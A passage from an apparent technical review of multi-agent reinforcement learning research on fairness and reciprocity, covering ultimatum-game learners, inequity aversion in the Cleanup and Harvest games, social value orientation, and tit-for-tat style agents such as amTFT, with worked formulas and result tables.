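| 4 | 0.3 | yes | at least 11.1 each | 29 / 29 / 29 / 13 |

Games with 10 and 100 agents also ended in acceptable divisions in every run, though those with 100 agents needed a lower learning rate. A proposer with β = 0.3 wants the same division as a selfish one, so the third row also suggests that a fair-minded responder would get little more than the minimum it will accept from a selfish learner.

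De Jong and colleagues call these solutions human, but they compared them with the predictions of the Fehr-Schmidt model, and no people took part. The learned offer of 27.7 percent is well below the human average of about 40 percent. The threshold alone would produce offers of 40 percent only if α were 2. The experiments gave every agent the same weights, but a mixed population would come closer to the human average. If 40 percent of proposers had β above 1/2 and offered half, and the rest offered 27.7 percent, the average would be about 37 percent. In their overview, de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that the match with people is qualitative and suggest estimating a human partner's weights from a few test games.

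Some of the equality in the table doesn't come from the fairness terms. With three agents, the first could keep about 64 and leave the others just enough to accept. It ends up with 41 because the second agent is learning too. Both raise their demands at the same pace until the third has only the minimum it will accept, and then neither can gain unless the other demands less.

The same automata also played the Nash bargaining game, in which all agents state their claims at once and everyone gets nothing if the claims add up to more than the amount available. Everyone claiming everything is an equilibrium, so selfish play can again leave everyone with nothing. Two automata with the original learning rule never maintained a valid division. With the modified rule, they did so in every run and together earned 96.4 of the 100 available. Groups of three or four succeeded in 93 percent of runs without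 the option to reject an unfair result, and in all runs with it. All of these learners had the Homo Egualis utility, so the results do not show how selfish automata would have done.

### When an equal split seems unfair

People do not always think equal shares are fair. De Jong and colleagues asked 160 students and staff how they would divide imaginary sums of between 10 and 100,000 euros. When the other person was equally wealthy, the average offer was 45 percent of the smallest sum and about 25 percent of the largest. When the other person was ten times poorer, the averages rose to about 65 and 45 percent. When the other person was ten times richer, they fell to about 30 and 15 percent. Homo Egualis cannot explain an offer above half, because such an offer costs the proposer money and leaves the proposer with less than the other person.

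Their solution, which they call priority awareness, replaces each payoff x in the formula with a perceived payoff:

perceived x = (w/p) · x + (1 − w) · x

Here p is the person's priority and w, between 0 and 1, is how much the priority matters. A higher priority makes a payoff feel smaller. If a rich proposer has priority 1, a poor responder has priority 4 and w is 1 for both, a split that gives the proposer 20 and the responder 80 feels equal, since 20/1 = 80/4. Each person has a range of acceptable weights, and a division is acceptable if at least one weight in each person's range gives that person positive utility.

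De Jong and colleagues also applied the model to a robot that fetches goods from two places, A and B, in a shop. Customers want the item at A 60 percent of the time. Putting the robot at A would minimise the average wait, but in an earlier survey 45 of 50 people put it elsewhere, mostly between A and the midpoint. If the distance from A to B is 2, the model with a weight of w = 1 puts the robot 0.6 from A, which was also the most common answer. Lower weights move it towards the midpoint, so the model can fit any position from 0.6 to 1, which makes the agreement less impressive. The model also assumes that priorities are true and known to all, but a selfish agent would have reason to exaggerate its own.

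### Fair splits from ordinary Q-learning

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Decoding fairness*, 2024) found that agents can learn to split money evenly even when each is rewarded only for its own share. Two Q-learners play each other repeatedly and take turns as proposer. The proposer offers a low share (usually 0.3), half, or a high share (usually 0.8), and the responder picks one of the same three values as its threshold, the least it will accept. Each player keeps a separate table of value estimates for each role. The state is the last round's offer and threshold, so there are nine states with three actions each. The players choose at random 1 percent of the time.

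Zheng and colleagues varied the learning rate η and the discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Even splits dominate when η is small and γ is large, so the learners retain past experience and give future rewards more weight. The table shows the results for a low offer of 0.3.

| η | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly even splits, some low offers accepted |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers accepted |
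| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable mixture, including even splits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, proposers choose almost at random |

At η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, fair play also becomes less common as the low offer rises. Nearly all play is fair when the low offer is 0.1, about 80 percent when it is 0.25, and roughly half when it is 0.45.

Combinations of offers and demands that produce no deal disappear first. If the proposer then offers half to a responder that would accept less, the proposer learns to offer less. The responder still occasionally demands half. Either the proposer raises its offer and the pair settles on an even split, or the responder goes back to accepting less and the pair settles on the low split. Zheng and colleagues found that further exploration rarely changes the split once a pair has settled on it.

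The role of γ is easiest to see if one player is always the responder, a version that gave similar results. Accepting 0.3 forever is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then receiving half forever is worth γ · 0.5/(1 − γ), which is more if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.9, even four refusals in a row would leave the responder better off if the proposer then started offering half. At γ = 0.1, the responder loses more by refusing once than it could ever gain from better offers later.

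Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising long-run reward is enough to explain fairness. Their simulations show that selfish learners can develop a habit of refusing low offers, which supports the view that people learn fairness in repeated dealings. But the pairs played for about 100 million rounds, so the model does not directly explain why people reject a stranger's offer in a single game. The available offers also favoured an even split, because half was the only choice between a low share and a very generous one. Nothing in the rewards would make learners prefer 50 percent to 45 or 55. In their later review, Zheng and colleagues describe a version in which players on a grid raise or lower their offers and thresholds step by step. Long memory and giving weight to future rewards generally led to more fairness in that version too.

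### Adding fairness as a second objective

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave each Q-learner a fairness table in addition to its money table. Both players receive a fairness reward r when their payoffs are equal. Each agent chooses its action using a weighted sum of the two tables' estimates, with weight 1 − ω on money and ω on fairness. The roles are fixed, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

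As ω rises, the share of proposers who offer half increases from about 85 percent to nearly 100. Responders change less steadily. With r = 0.2, most insist on half at ω = 0.2, most would accept the low offer at ω = 0.5, and most insist on half again at ω = 0.8.

Proposers occasionally make low offers at random, which helps explain the reversal. Accepting an offer of 0.3 earns the responder 0.3 · (1 − ω). Rejecting it earns 0.2 · ω, because two payoffs of zero are equal and count as fair. Accepting therefore earns more at ω = 0.5 (0.15 against 0.10), while rejecting earns more at ω = 0.8 (0.16 against 0.06). At ω = 0.2, accepting also earns more immediately, but proposers still have an incentive to offer less, so a refusal can bring better offers later. By ω = 0.5, proposers' own rewards lead them to offer half, so refusing an accidental low offer brings the responder no later benefit.

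Too much weight on fairness can reduce welfare. At ω = 1, responders choose all three thresholds about equally often. Those who demand 0.8 reject an offer of half, so about a third of deals fail, yet every failure counts as a success under the fairness reward. Homo Egualis avoids this because it always includes the agent's own payoff, which makes an equal split better than no deal.

### Whether fairness must be built in

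Zhang and colleagues also changed the proposer's information. In the earlier simulations, the proposer had access to the responder's last threshold, which a human proposer usually cannot see. When the proposer had only its own last offer to go on and was rewarded only for money, a responder with little or no concern for fairness ended up accepting low offers almost every time. Giving the responder alone enough concern for fairness restored even splits. In the Homo Egualis experiments, too, the responder's α was enough to protect it from a proposer that tried to keep everything.

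Selfish Q-learning can therefore replace a built-in preference only when the players meet many times, value the future and can observe enough about each other. An agent that meets a person only once has no chance to teach or learn, so it needs a suitable offer or threshold from the start.

Designers can teach machines fairness with examples instead of a formula. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) stopped using the Homo Egualis formula and had automata play in pairs across a network in which a few agents have many connections. Any division can become the norm if enough agents adopt it, so the designer can add agents that always play the division people want. The automata reached agreement, and did so much more easily when they could drop partners who treated them badly. Adding reputations had no convincing benefit.

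Some agents may not follow a fairness rule, whether it comes from a formula or from examples. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, object that existing models generally assume every agent will follow them, and propose adding the sanctions that people use against selfish players. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, model a population in which a few agents programmed to make and demand high offers help fairness persist.

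## Cleanup and Harvest: agents penalised for unequal rewards

In the ultimatum game each player receives one payoff, so payoffs are easy to compare. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect rewards over a thousand steps, and the damage from selfish behaviour appears long afterwards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the Fehr-Schmidt utility to such games. Later studies changed the method for agents with unequal abilities, for agents that cannot see each other's rewards, and for groups in which a concern for equality does not lead agents to do the shared work.

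### Comparing rewards over time

Applying the Fehr-Schmidt formula separately at every step would mostly pick up accidents of timing. Two agents that each eat one apple every ten steps are equally well off, but whichever ate last would look richer. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent j a smoothed reward trace, a running total in which older rewards count for less:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

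Here r is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so the old trace shrinks to 0.891 of its size at each step, and the reward from an apple counts half as much after six steps.

In a group of N agents, agent i then learns from a modified reward:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α/(N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β/(N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

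Hughes and colleagues compare the α term, for being behind, to envy and the β term, for being ahead, to guilt, hence the names "envy penalty" and "guilt penalty" below. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These weights cannot be compared with those for a single payoff, because an apple stays in the trace for many steps and the agent is penalised repeatedly for the same lead.

Suppose three agents have traces of 2, 1 and 0, and agent A now eats an apple.

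| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in this step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New trace | 2.78 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Envy penalty (α = 5) | 0 | 4.73 | 9.18 |
| Guilt penalty (β = 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Modified reward | 0.88 | −4.75 | −9.18 |

A is ahead of B by 1.89 and ahead of C by 2.78. The average lead is 2.34, and 5 percent of that is 0.12. C is behind A by 2.78 and behind B by 0.89, which averages 1.84, and five times that is 9.18.

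In both games, agents can also fire a fining beam that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. If C fines A in this step, A's trace falls to −47.2 and C's to −1. C is then behind only B, and its modified reward is −6.88 instead of −9.18. Fining therefore raises C's modified reward immediately, although it lowers C's material reward.

### Early warning of a distant loss

In Harvest, an empty cell has a 5 percent chance of growing a new apple in each step if at least three apples are nearby, but only a 0.5 percent chance if there is one. An agent that strips a patch gains immediately, but the group loses apples over hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning has trouble connecting an action with such a late result because so much else happens in between.

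Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works as an early warning. An agent that takes more than the others gets ahead of them within a few steps, which triggers the guilt penalty. The envy penalty acts indirectly, by giving the agents with lower rewards a reason to fine the one ahead soon after it overharvests.

To test this, they delivered the penalties later than the behaviour that caused them. The guilt penalty then no longer helped in Cleanup, and the envy penalty no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. Timing therefore matters, as the early-warning account predicts. This is weaker evidence that the penalty stands in for the distant loss, because agents learn less from any penalty that comes late.

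### What the two penalties achieved in 2018

The agents played in groups of five. Each agent had its own neural network and a view of 15 by 15 cells. Selfish learners failed to cooperate in either game.

| Game | Guilt penalty | Envy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain if nearly all agents have it | No gain |
| Harvest | Small gain even if all five have it | Large gain even if only one of five has it |

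When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this produces apples for others to eat. The envy penalty gives agents no similar incentive to clean. Fining an apple-eater may interrupt its routine, but it does not make cleaning more attractive, and the cleaner incurs the envy penalty while it works.

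Harvest requires agents to hold back instead of doing something extra. The guilt penalty guides them poorly because the arrangement of apples changes quickly, and the same lead can come from careful or careless picking. Fines work better because they reach an agent at the place and time of the overharvesting. A single agent with the envy penalty was enough to keep the orchard alive, but the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines, much as people do in laboratory games with punishment.

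A simplified calculation for large groups shows why one agent with the guilt penalty achieves so little. Suppose a cooperator earns c in the short run and a defector earns a larger amount, d. If a share p of the group cooperates, a defector earns (d − c)p more than the group average. With a guilt weight of b, defecting is worth d − b(d − c)p, which is less than c only if bp is greater than 1. At b = 2, guilt deters defection only if more than half the group is cooperating.

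Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with the guilt penalty are easy to exploit. A selfish agent in their group can stay in the orchard while they clean, and the guilt penalty doesn't make them stop cleaning.

Their agents also behaved somewhat like people in three small games modelled on the dictator game. In one, an agent could press a button that sent its uneaten apples to another agent. Selfish agents did not press the button. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed it significantly more often, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another, an agent with the envy penalty removed apples from a richer partner without gaining any itself.

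### How well the results held up

Later studies support the Cleanup result more clearly than the Harvest result. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained the 2018 agent with a different learning algorithm and retuned weights. In Cleanup, five selfish agents together earned 248 per episode and five inequity-averse agents earned 964. In Harvest with seven agents, the selfish group earned 211 and the inequity-averse group averaged −1,935. Only fines can push the total that low. That average varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 4,576.

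Two other comparisons in Harvest gave opposite results. Demir and colleagues found that inequity aversion did better than selfish learning with ten identical agents and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used two agents and measured 0.43 apples per step for inequity-averse agents and 0.49 for selfish ones, but they trained each method only once in that game. The envy penalty seems risky where agents can impose heavy fines, because the incentive that restrains a greedy agent can also start a fight.

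### Agents with unequal abilities

The 2018 method treats any difference in rewards as a sign that somebody is taking too much. This makes sense only if the agents are alike. Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem using a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers, and the column player always gets five extra years for an earlier conviction.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
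|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both players cooperate, the column player is 5 behind. Defecting against a cooperator earns it 1 more and cuts the gap to 2, so with the Fehr-Schmidt utility its gain from defecting rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. Envy makes the disadvantaged player less willing to cooperate, although the other player has done nothing wrong.

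Their remedy is to measure each agent against its own range before comparing it with others:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same step turns both players' payoffs into 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The gap under mutual cooperation disappears, so a column player that now defects gets ahead of its partner and incurs the guilt penalty. The idea resembles the priority awareness of de Jong and colleagues, but here the scale comes from the agent's own experience rather than from a stated priority.

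Demir and colleagues make two further changes. They multiply α and β by a factor for each type of agent, so that agents with more influence over the others face larger penalties. They also let agents compare themselves using only local information. An agent reads the traces of the agents it can see. For those it can't see, it uses the most recent estimate held by an agent in view.

One test of the combination used ten agents in Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. With the 2018 penalties, the low earners were always behind and received such large penalties that they stopped moving, while the high earners collected the apples. With the combination, both types harvested and fired at each other less. In Coins, one agent earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. Selfish learners took every coin they could reach and averaged about zero. The 2018 penalties produced some cooperation,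 and the combination led both agents to collect only their own colour.

Agents can differ in ability as well as reward. When five of the ten agents in Harvest had a wider beam, the 2018 penalties raised returns but widened the gap between the two types of agent, and the new version removed that gap.

One weakness is that the designer has to choose the factors for each type in advance. They were 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners in Harvest, and 4 and 12 in Coins. Demir and colleagues also made all three changes together in the main comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They did not try the method in Cleanup, where agents with identical abilities end up in unequal roles.

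The measure also depends on the rewards an agent has already experienced. A single fine of 50, as in the 2018 games, would stretch an agent's range so much that collecting an apple would hardly change the agent's position within it. The version of Harvest used with this measure has no fines.

### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

Reading another agent's reward is easy in a simulation. Outside one, a machine can usually watch what others do but has no access to the number they are trying to raise. Mohamed and colleagues replace this number with an estimate based on the agent's own experience. Each agent i trains a model f to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. It then applies the model to agent j:

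estimated rⱼ = fᵢ(j's observation, j's action, j's next observation)

An agent that has eaten apples thus recognises the reward another agent gets from eating one. It uses these reward estimates in the same traces and penalties as before.

Traces have a further defect in Cleanup, because they record only past rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead to each trace:

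xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + [(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)] · γ · Vᵢ(j's next observation)

Vᵢ is agent i's estimate of the future reward it would earn in j's position, and the fraction converts that estimate to the scale of the trace.

The table gives results for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs. The benevolent agents in the last row receive a bonus for the others' average success instead of a penalty for inequality. The right-hand column divides the benevolent group's total of 1,530 by each group's total. This ratio resembles a price of anarchy, but it uses a measured total because the highest possible total is unknown.

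| Agents | Total return | Poorest agent | 1,530 ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 1.6 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 1.1 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 1 |

The benevolent group earned the most but split into eaters and cleaners. Its two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. In the group with estimated rewards and the look-ahead, the two poorest did 51 percent of the cleaning, not far from the 40 percent they would have done if the work were divided equally.

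Look-ahead roughly doubled the total of the agents with estimated rewards, which is enough to explain their advantage over the inequity-averse agents with true rewards. The advantage did not come from using estimates. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, and a strong guilt penalty made them stop eating because every apple put them further ahead of the cleaners, so tuning settled on a weak penalty.

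The look-ahead can also do harm. In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited the view to 15 by 15 cells, the group with the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup unless the agents had a memory, and even then it recovered only partly. The reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The problem was judging the future from a small view of another part of the map. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also reduced their total from 573 to zero.

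In Harvest, the agents with estimated rewards earned 271, more than the selfish group's 211, but their poorest agent earned almost nothing. They didn't collapse as the 2018 agent did, because tuning gave them a weaker envy penalty and so less reason to fire.

The method assumes that the agents have similar rewards. Mohamed and colleagues broke this assumption in Cleanup by making each apple worth 2 to two of the five agents. All five still ate about the same number of apples, so those two earned about twice as much as the others. This division would be roughly equal by Demir and colleagues' measure, because each agent does equally well within its own range. Training still requires every agent's observations and actions, which competitors may be as unwilling to share as their rewards.

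Some tasks cannot be divided within one episode. In Escape Room, another of their test games, three of five agents must pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to open the door. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent track everyone's estimated earnings over many episodes and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead. The agents began to share the work of pulling the lever, and the worst-off agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so the wrong number of them often pulled the lever.

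### When equality does not get the river cleaned

Inequity aversion gives an agent no reason to help a partner that is already level with it. With the envy penalty, the partner's further gain even counts against the agent. Wei and colleagues, in a paper dated 2022 that appeared as a preprint in July 2026, combine fairness with altruism, so that a partner's gain is always worth something. For two agents with non-negative returns, the utility is

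u = [s · (own return)^ρ + (1 − s) · (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where s, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agent's own return. The number ρ is at most 1 and controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and as ρ falls, equal divisions become more attractive. The table uses s = 0.3, which Wei and colleagues chose for both games.

| Own return / other's return | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
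|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 / 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 / 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

At ρ = 1, the agent does best by giving everything away. If both agents have ρ = 1, one has to accept what the other gives up. At ρ = 0.2, both prefer to share. The formula uses the rewards that follow an action, not the trace of past rewards, so a cleaner does not count as poor when its apples are still to come.

Wei and colleagues tested it with two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

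| Agents | Apples per step | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Each paid the group average | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Altruistic and fair (ρ = 0.2) | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

They then varied the two preferences separately. Putting more weight on the partner's return made the agents clean more, although too much weight left the work and the apples unevenly divided. Lowering ρ hardly changed how much the agents cleaned, but it divided the work and the apples more evenly. This is fairly direct evidence that, at least for two agents, altruism determines how much cleaning gets done and fairness who does it.

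In Harvest, agents trained with the combined utility (ρ = 0.6) collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for agents rewarded with the group average and 0.49 for selfish agents. Each method was again trained only once. The agents with the combined utility also rarely punished anyone, which avoids losing reward to fines but leaves them without a defence against a free-rider.

### Social value orientation and varied populations

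McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let designers choose a target anywhere between selfishness and altruism. They borrowed social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how a person likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. The current division is an angle:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

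An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 has an angle of about 18 degrees. Equal rewards give 45 degrees, and an agent that earns nothing while the others earn something is at 90. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |target angle − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters, and smoothed traces again take the place of single rewards. A target of 0 stands for selfishness, 45 for equality and 90 for pure altruism.

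The angle compares raw rewards, so it has the same problem with unequal agents as inequity aversion does. When Demir and colleagues gave low and high earners in Harvest a target of 45 degrees, both types fired equally often, but the high earners were out of the game more. The low earners had learned to aim at them because removing a high earner narrows the gap. Rescaling the traces ended this targeting.

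McKee and colleagues compared populations whose agents all had the same target with populations whose agents had different ones. Each population had 30 agents, five of which played together in each episode. In uniform populations, all agents shared a target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In varied populations, each agent drew its target from a bell curve with a mean between 15 and 75 degrees. In their version of Harvest, apples grow in separate patches. Equality is scored from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents earn the same.

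| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Pure altruists produced a lot but divided it unequally. Each has a target of earning nothing while others earn something, and they cannot all reach it. Most of them did the unpaid work, while a few mostly took the apples. Populations with a mean target of 75 degrees avoided much of this split, and in Cleanup they also produced more than three times as much. Agents with higher targets cleaned more and set off for the river while there were still apples to eat.

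Across all populations, the median agent in Harvest earned 27.8 in varied groups and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps agents learn policies that work with many partners. The evidence for variety itself is weaker than these numbers suggest, because there was no uniform population at 75 degrees. At 45 degrees, where the means match, variety raised the Harvest total only modestly and left the Cleanup total close to zero. Among the varied populations, a wider spread went with higher median returns in Harvest when the mean was high, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. A high average concern for others may explain much of the gain.

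The near-zero totals at 45 degrees fit the view that a preference for equal rewards is not enough to make agents clean the river, though McKee and colleagues had tuned w for altruists, which may have put the other populations at a disadvantage. The designer also has to set each agent's target before training, whereas agents in D3C learn how much weight to give each other's rewards. Because the target doesn't change with partners' behaviour, an agent with a high one keeps cleaning for partners that never clean, unlike the reciprocating agents that other researchers have trained in the same games.

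## Tit-for-tat for learning agents

Tit-for-tat is hard to program in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest because moves are not labelled as cooperation or defection. In Cleanup, whether a step towards the orchard counts as defection depends on how dirty the river is and what the other agents are doing. To reciprocate, an agent must learn what cooperation looks like, detect when its partner stops cooperating, and respond so that the partner gains nothing by stopping.

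Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it starts by cooperating, retaliates against defection, forgives a partner that returns to cooperation, and is easy to understand. Clarity matters especially when the partner is a learning program, because the program changes its behaviour only if its reward drops soon enough after a defection for it to connect the two.

### Switching between two policies

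Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, train two policies in self-play before the agent plays with others, so they don't have to define cooperation by hand. For the cooperative policy, both copies receive the sum of the two rewards. For the selfish policy, each copy receives only its own reward. In Coins, the cooperative policy collects coins of its own colour and the selfish policy takes every coin within reach.

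The finished agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates the reward the partner can expect after that move and the reward the partner could have expected from following the cooperative policy. It adds the difference, which is the partner's gain from deviating, to a running balance. Once the balance passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k turns, with k large enough that the partner's losses outweigh its gain. The agent then clears the balance and cooperates again.

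In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, punishment must last at least two rounds to make defection worse than cooperation. A partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2, then loses at least 2 in each round of punishment because it earns at most 1 instead of 3. With one round of punishment, a partner that always defected would alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, the same as for cooperating. With two rounds, its average would fall to about 2.3.

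The threshold is there because the estimates are noisy, and a very low one would lead the agent to punish partners that had done nothing wrong. But if the threshold were very high, a partner could keep taking small gains.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point but takes 2 from the other player. Both players do best if they keep returning the ball. The researchers also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners. The learners learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with amTFT because cooperation earned them more.

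The method requires the agent to know the partner's rewards and to have a good enough model of the game to estimate what would have happened after a different move. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues describe a related method in which the agent defects whenever its own recent rewards are too low, so it does not have to evaluate the partner's individual moves.

### Matching a partner's effect on others

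Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put reciprocity into the reward. They train selfish learners together with "imitators", which receive the ordinary reward of the game plus a penalty:

penalty = −(own niceness − partner's niceness)²

Niceness measures how an agent's recent actions affect the other's future reward. For a single action by the partner, it is

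n = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the imitator's expected reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its expected reward once the partner has taken action a. A harmful action has negative niceness. The imitator adds up the niceness of the partner's successive actions and gives older ones less weight, so it eventually forgives.

The imitator learns these estimates from the partner's actions and its own reward. In 100 test episodes of Coins, the average estimate was −0.35 when the partner took a coin of the imitator's colour and within 0.01 of zero for everything else. To judge its own niceness, the imitator applies the same estimates to its own actions, as if the two had changed places. This works only if both have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in what the partner sees.

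Unlike inequity aversion, which compares what agents have earned, this penalty compares how they treat each other. Because the difference is squared, an imitator is also penalized for being nicer than its partner. In Cleanup, it therefore has a reason to stop cleaning for a partner that never cleans, while an agent with the guilt penalty does not.

In Coins, a selfish learner paired with an imitator took fewer wrong coins than one paired with another selfish learner. Eccles and colleagues also put one selfish learner in a group with four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the selfish learner came to lead regular trips to the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, groups with imitators at first stripped the orchard, as selfish groups do, but later recovered. Selfish groups picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway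 for an even pace.

The selfish learner cooperated only because the imitators responded to it. After it had learned to clean, Eccles and colleagues continued training several copies of it together, and cleaning and total reward quickly fell. Imitators that copied their partner's usual movements without the niceness penalty performed no better than selfish agents. With the penalty alone, groups sometimes cooperated, but results varied more between runs, partly because the estimates are poor for actions that the partner rarely takes.

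Neither version of the imitator matched amTFT's near-perfect cooperation in Coins. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT gives a clearer signal because it switches between two very different policies, while an imitator adjusts gradually. But amTFT is harder to use in a game like Cleanup, where the highest total reward requires some agents to clean while others eat, and several divisions of the work are equally good. An agent trained to expect one division could mistake a partner that follows a different one for a defector.

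### Estimating the partner's reward from one's own

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, return to switching between two policies but let the agent learn both from its own reward. The agent estimates Q(s, own action, partner's action), the long-run reward it can expect from each pair of actions. To judge what an outcome is worth to the partner, it uses the same estimates with the seats exchanged:

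cooperative value = Q(s, own action, partner's action) + w · Q(s, partner's predicted action, own action)

The weight w sets how much the partner's position counts. A separate model uses recent play to predict how the partner will respond to each action. The defecting policy uses the same formula with a minus sign.

Morri and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the values for a single round with w = 1, assuming the agent predicts the partner's action correctly.

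| Agent's action / partner's action | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Defect / defect | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Under the cooperative formula, cooperating is the better choice whichever action the partner takes, as long as w is above 1/3. The agent behaves like an altruist who has to guess the partner's payoff. Under the defecting formula, the agent will give up some of its own reward to get ahead of the partner. By contrast, the selfish policy in amTFT is based only on the agent's own reward.

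The guess is reasonable if the partner's situation resembles the agent's own. Their payoffs can differ as long as both players rank the outcomes in the same order. When Morri and colleagues gave one player payoffs of 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with the cooperative policy still learned to cooperate.

To decide when to switch, the agent keeps a count G of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expects:

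new G = max(0, old G + expected value − actual value)

The expected value is what the agent would receive, on average, if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy. When G exceeds a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets G to 0 and cooperates again.

Suppose that the cooperative policy cooperates 90 percent of the time and the threshold is 5. While the agent cooperates, it expects 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 per round. A defection by the partner gives it 0 and raises G by 2.7, so two defections in a row trigger punishment. Each cooperative move by the partner lowers G by 0.3, so nine of them cancel one defection. Since G cannot fall below 0, a partner cannot offset a long run of defections by cooperating beforehand. However, it could defect once every ten rounds without triggering punishment and average 3.1 per round instead of 3.

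Unlike amTFT, which measures the partner's gains, the count measures the agent's losses, so the agent doesn't need the partner's reward. It still has to observe the state of the game and the partner's actions.

### Results against a selfish learner

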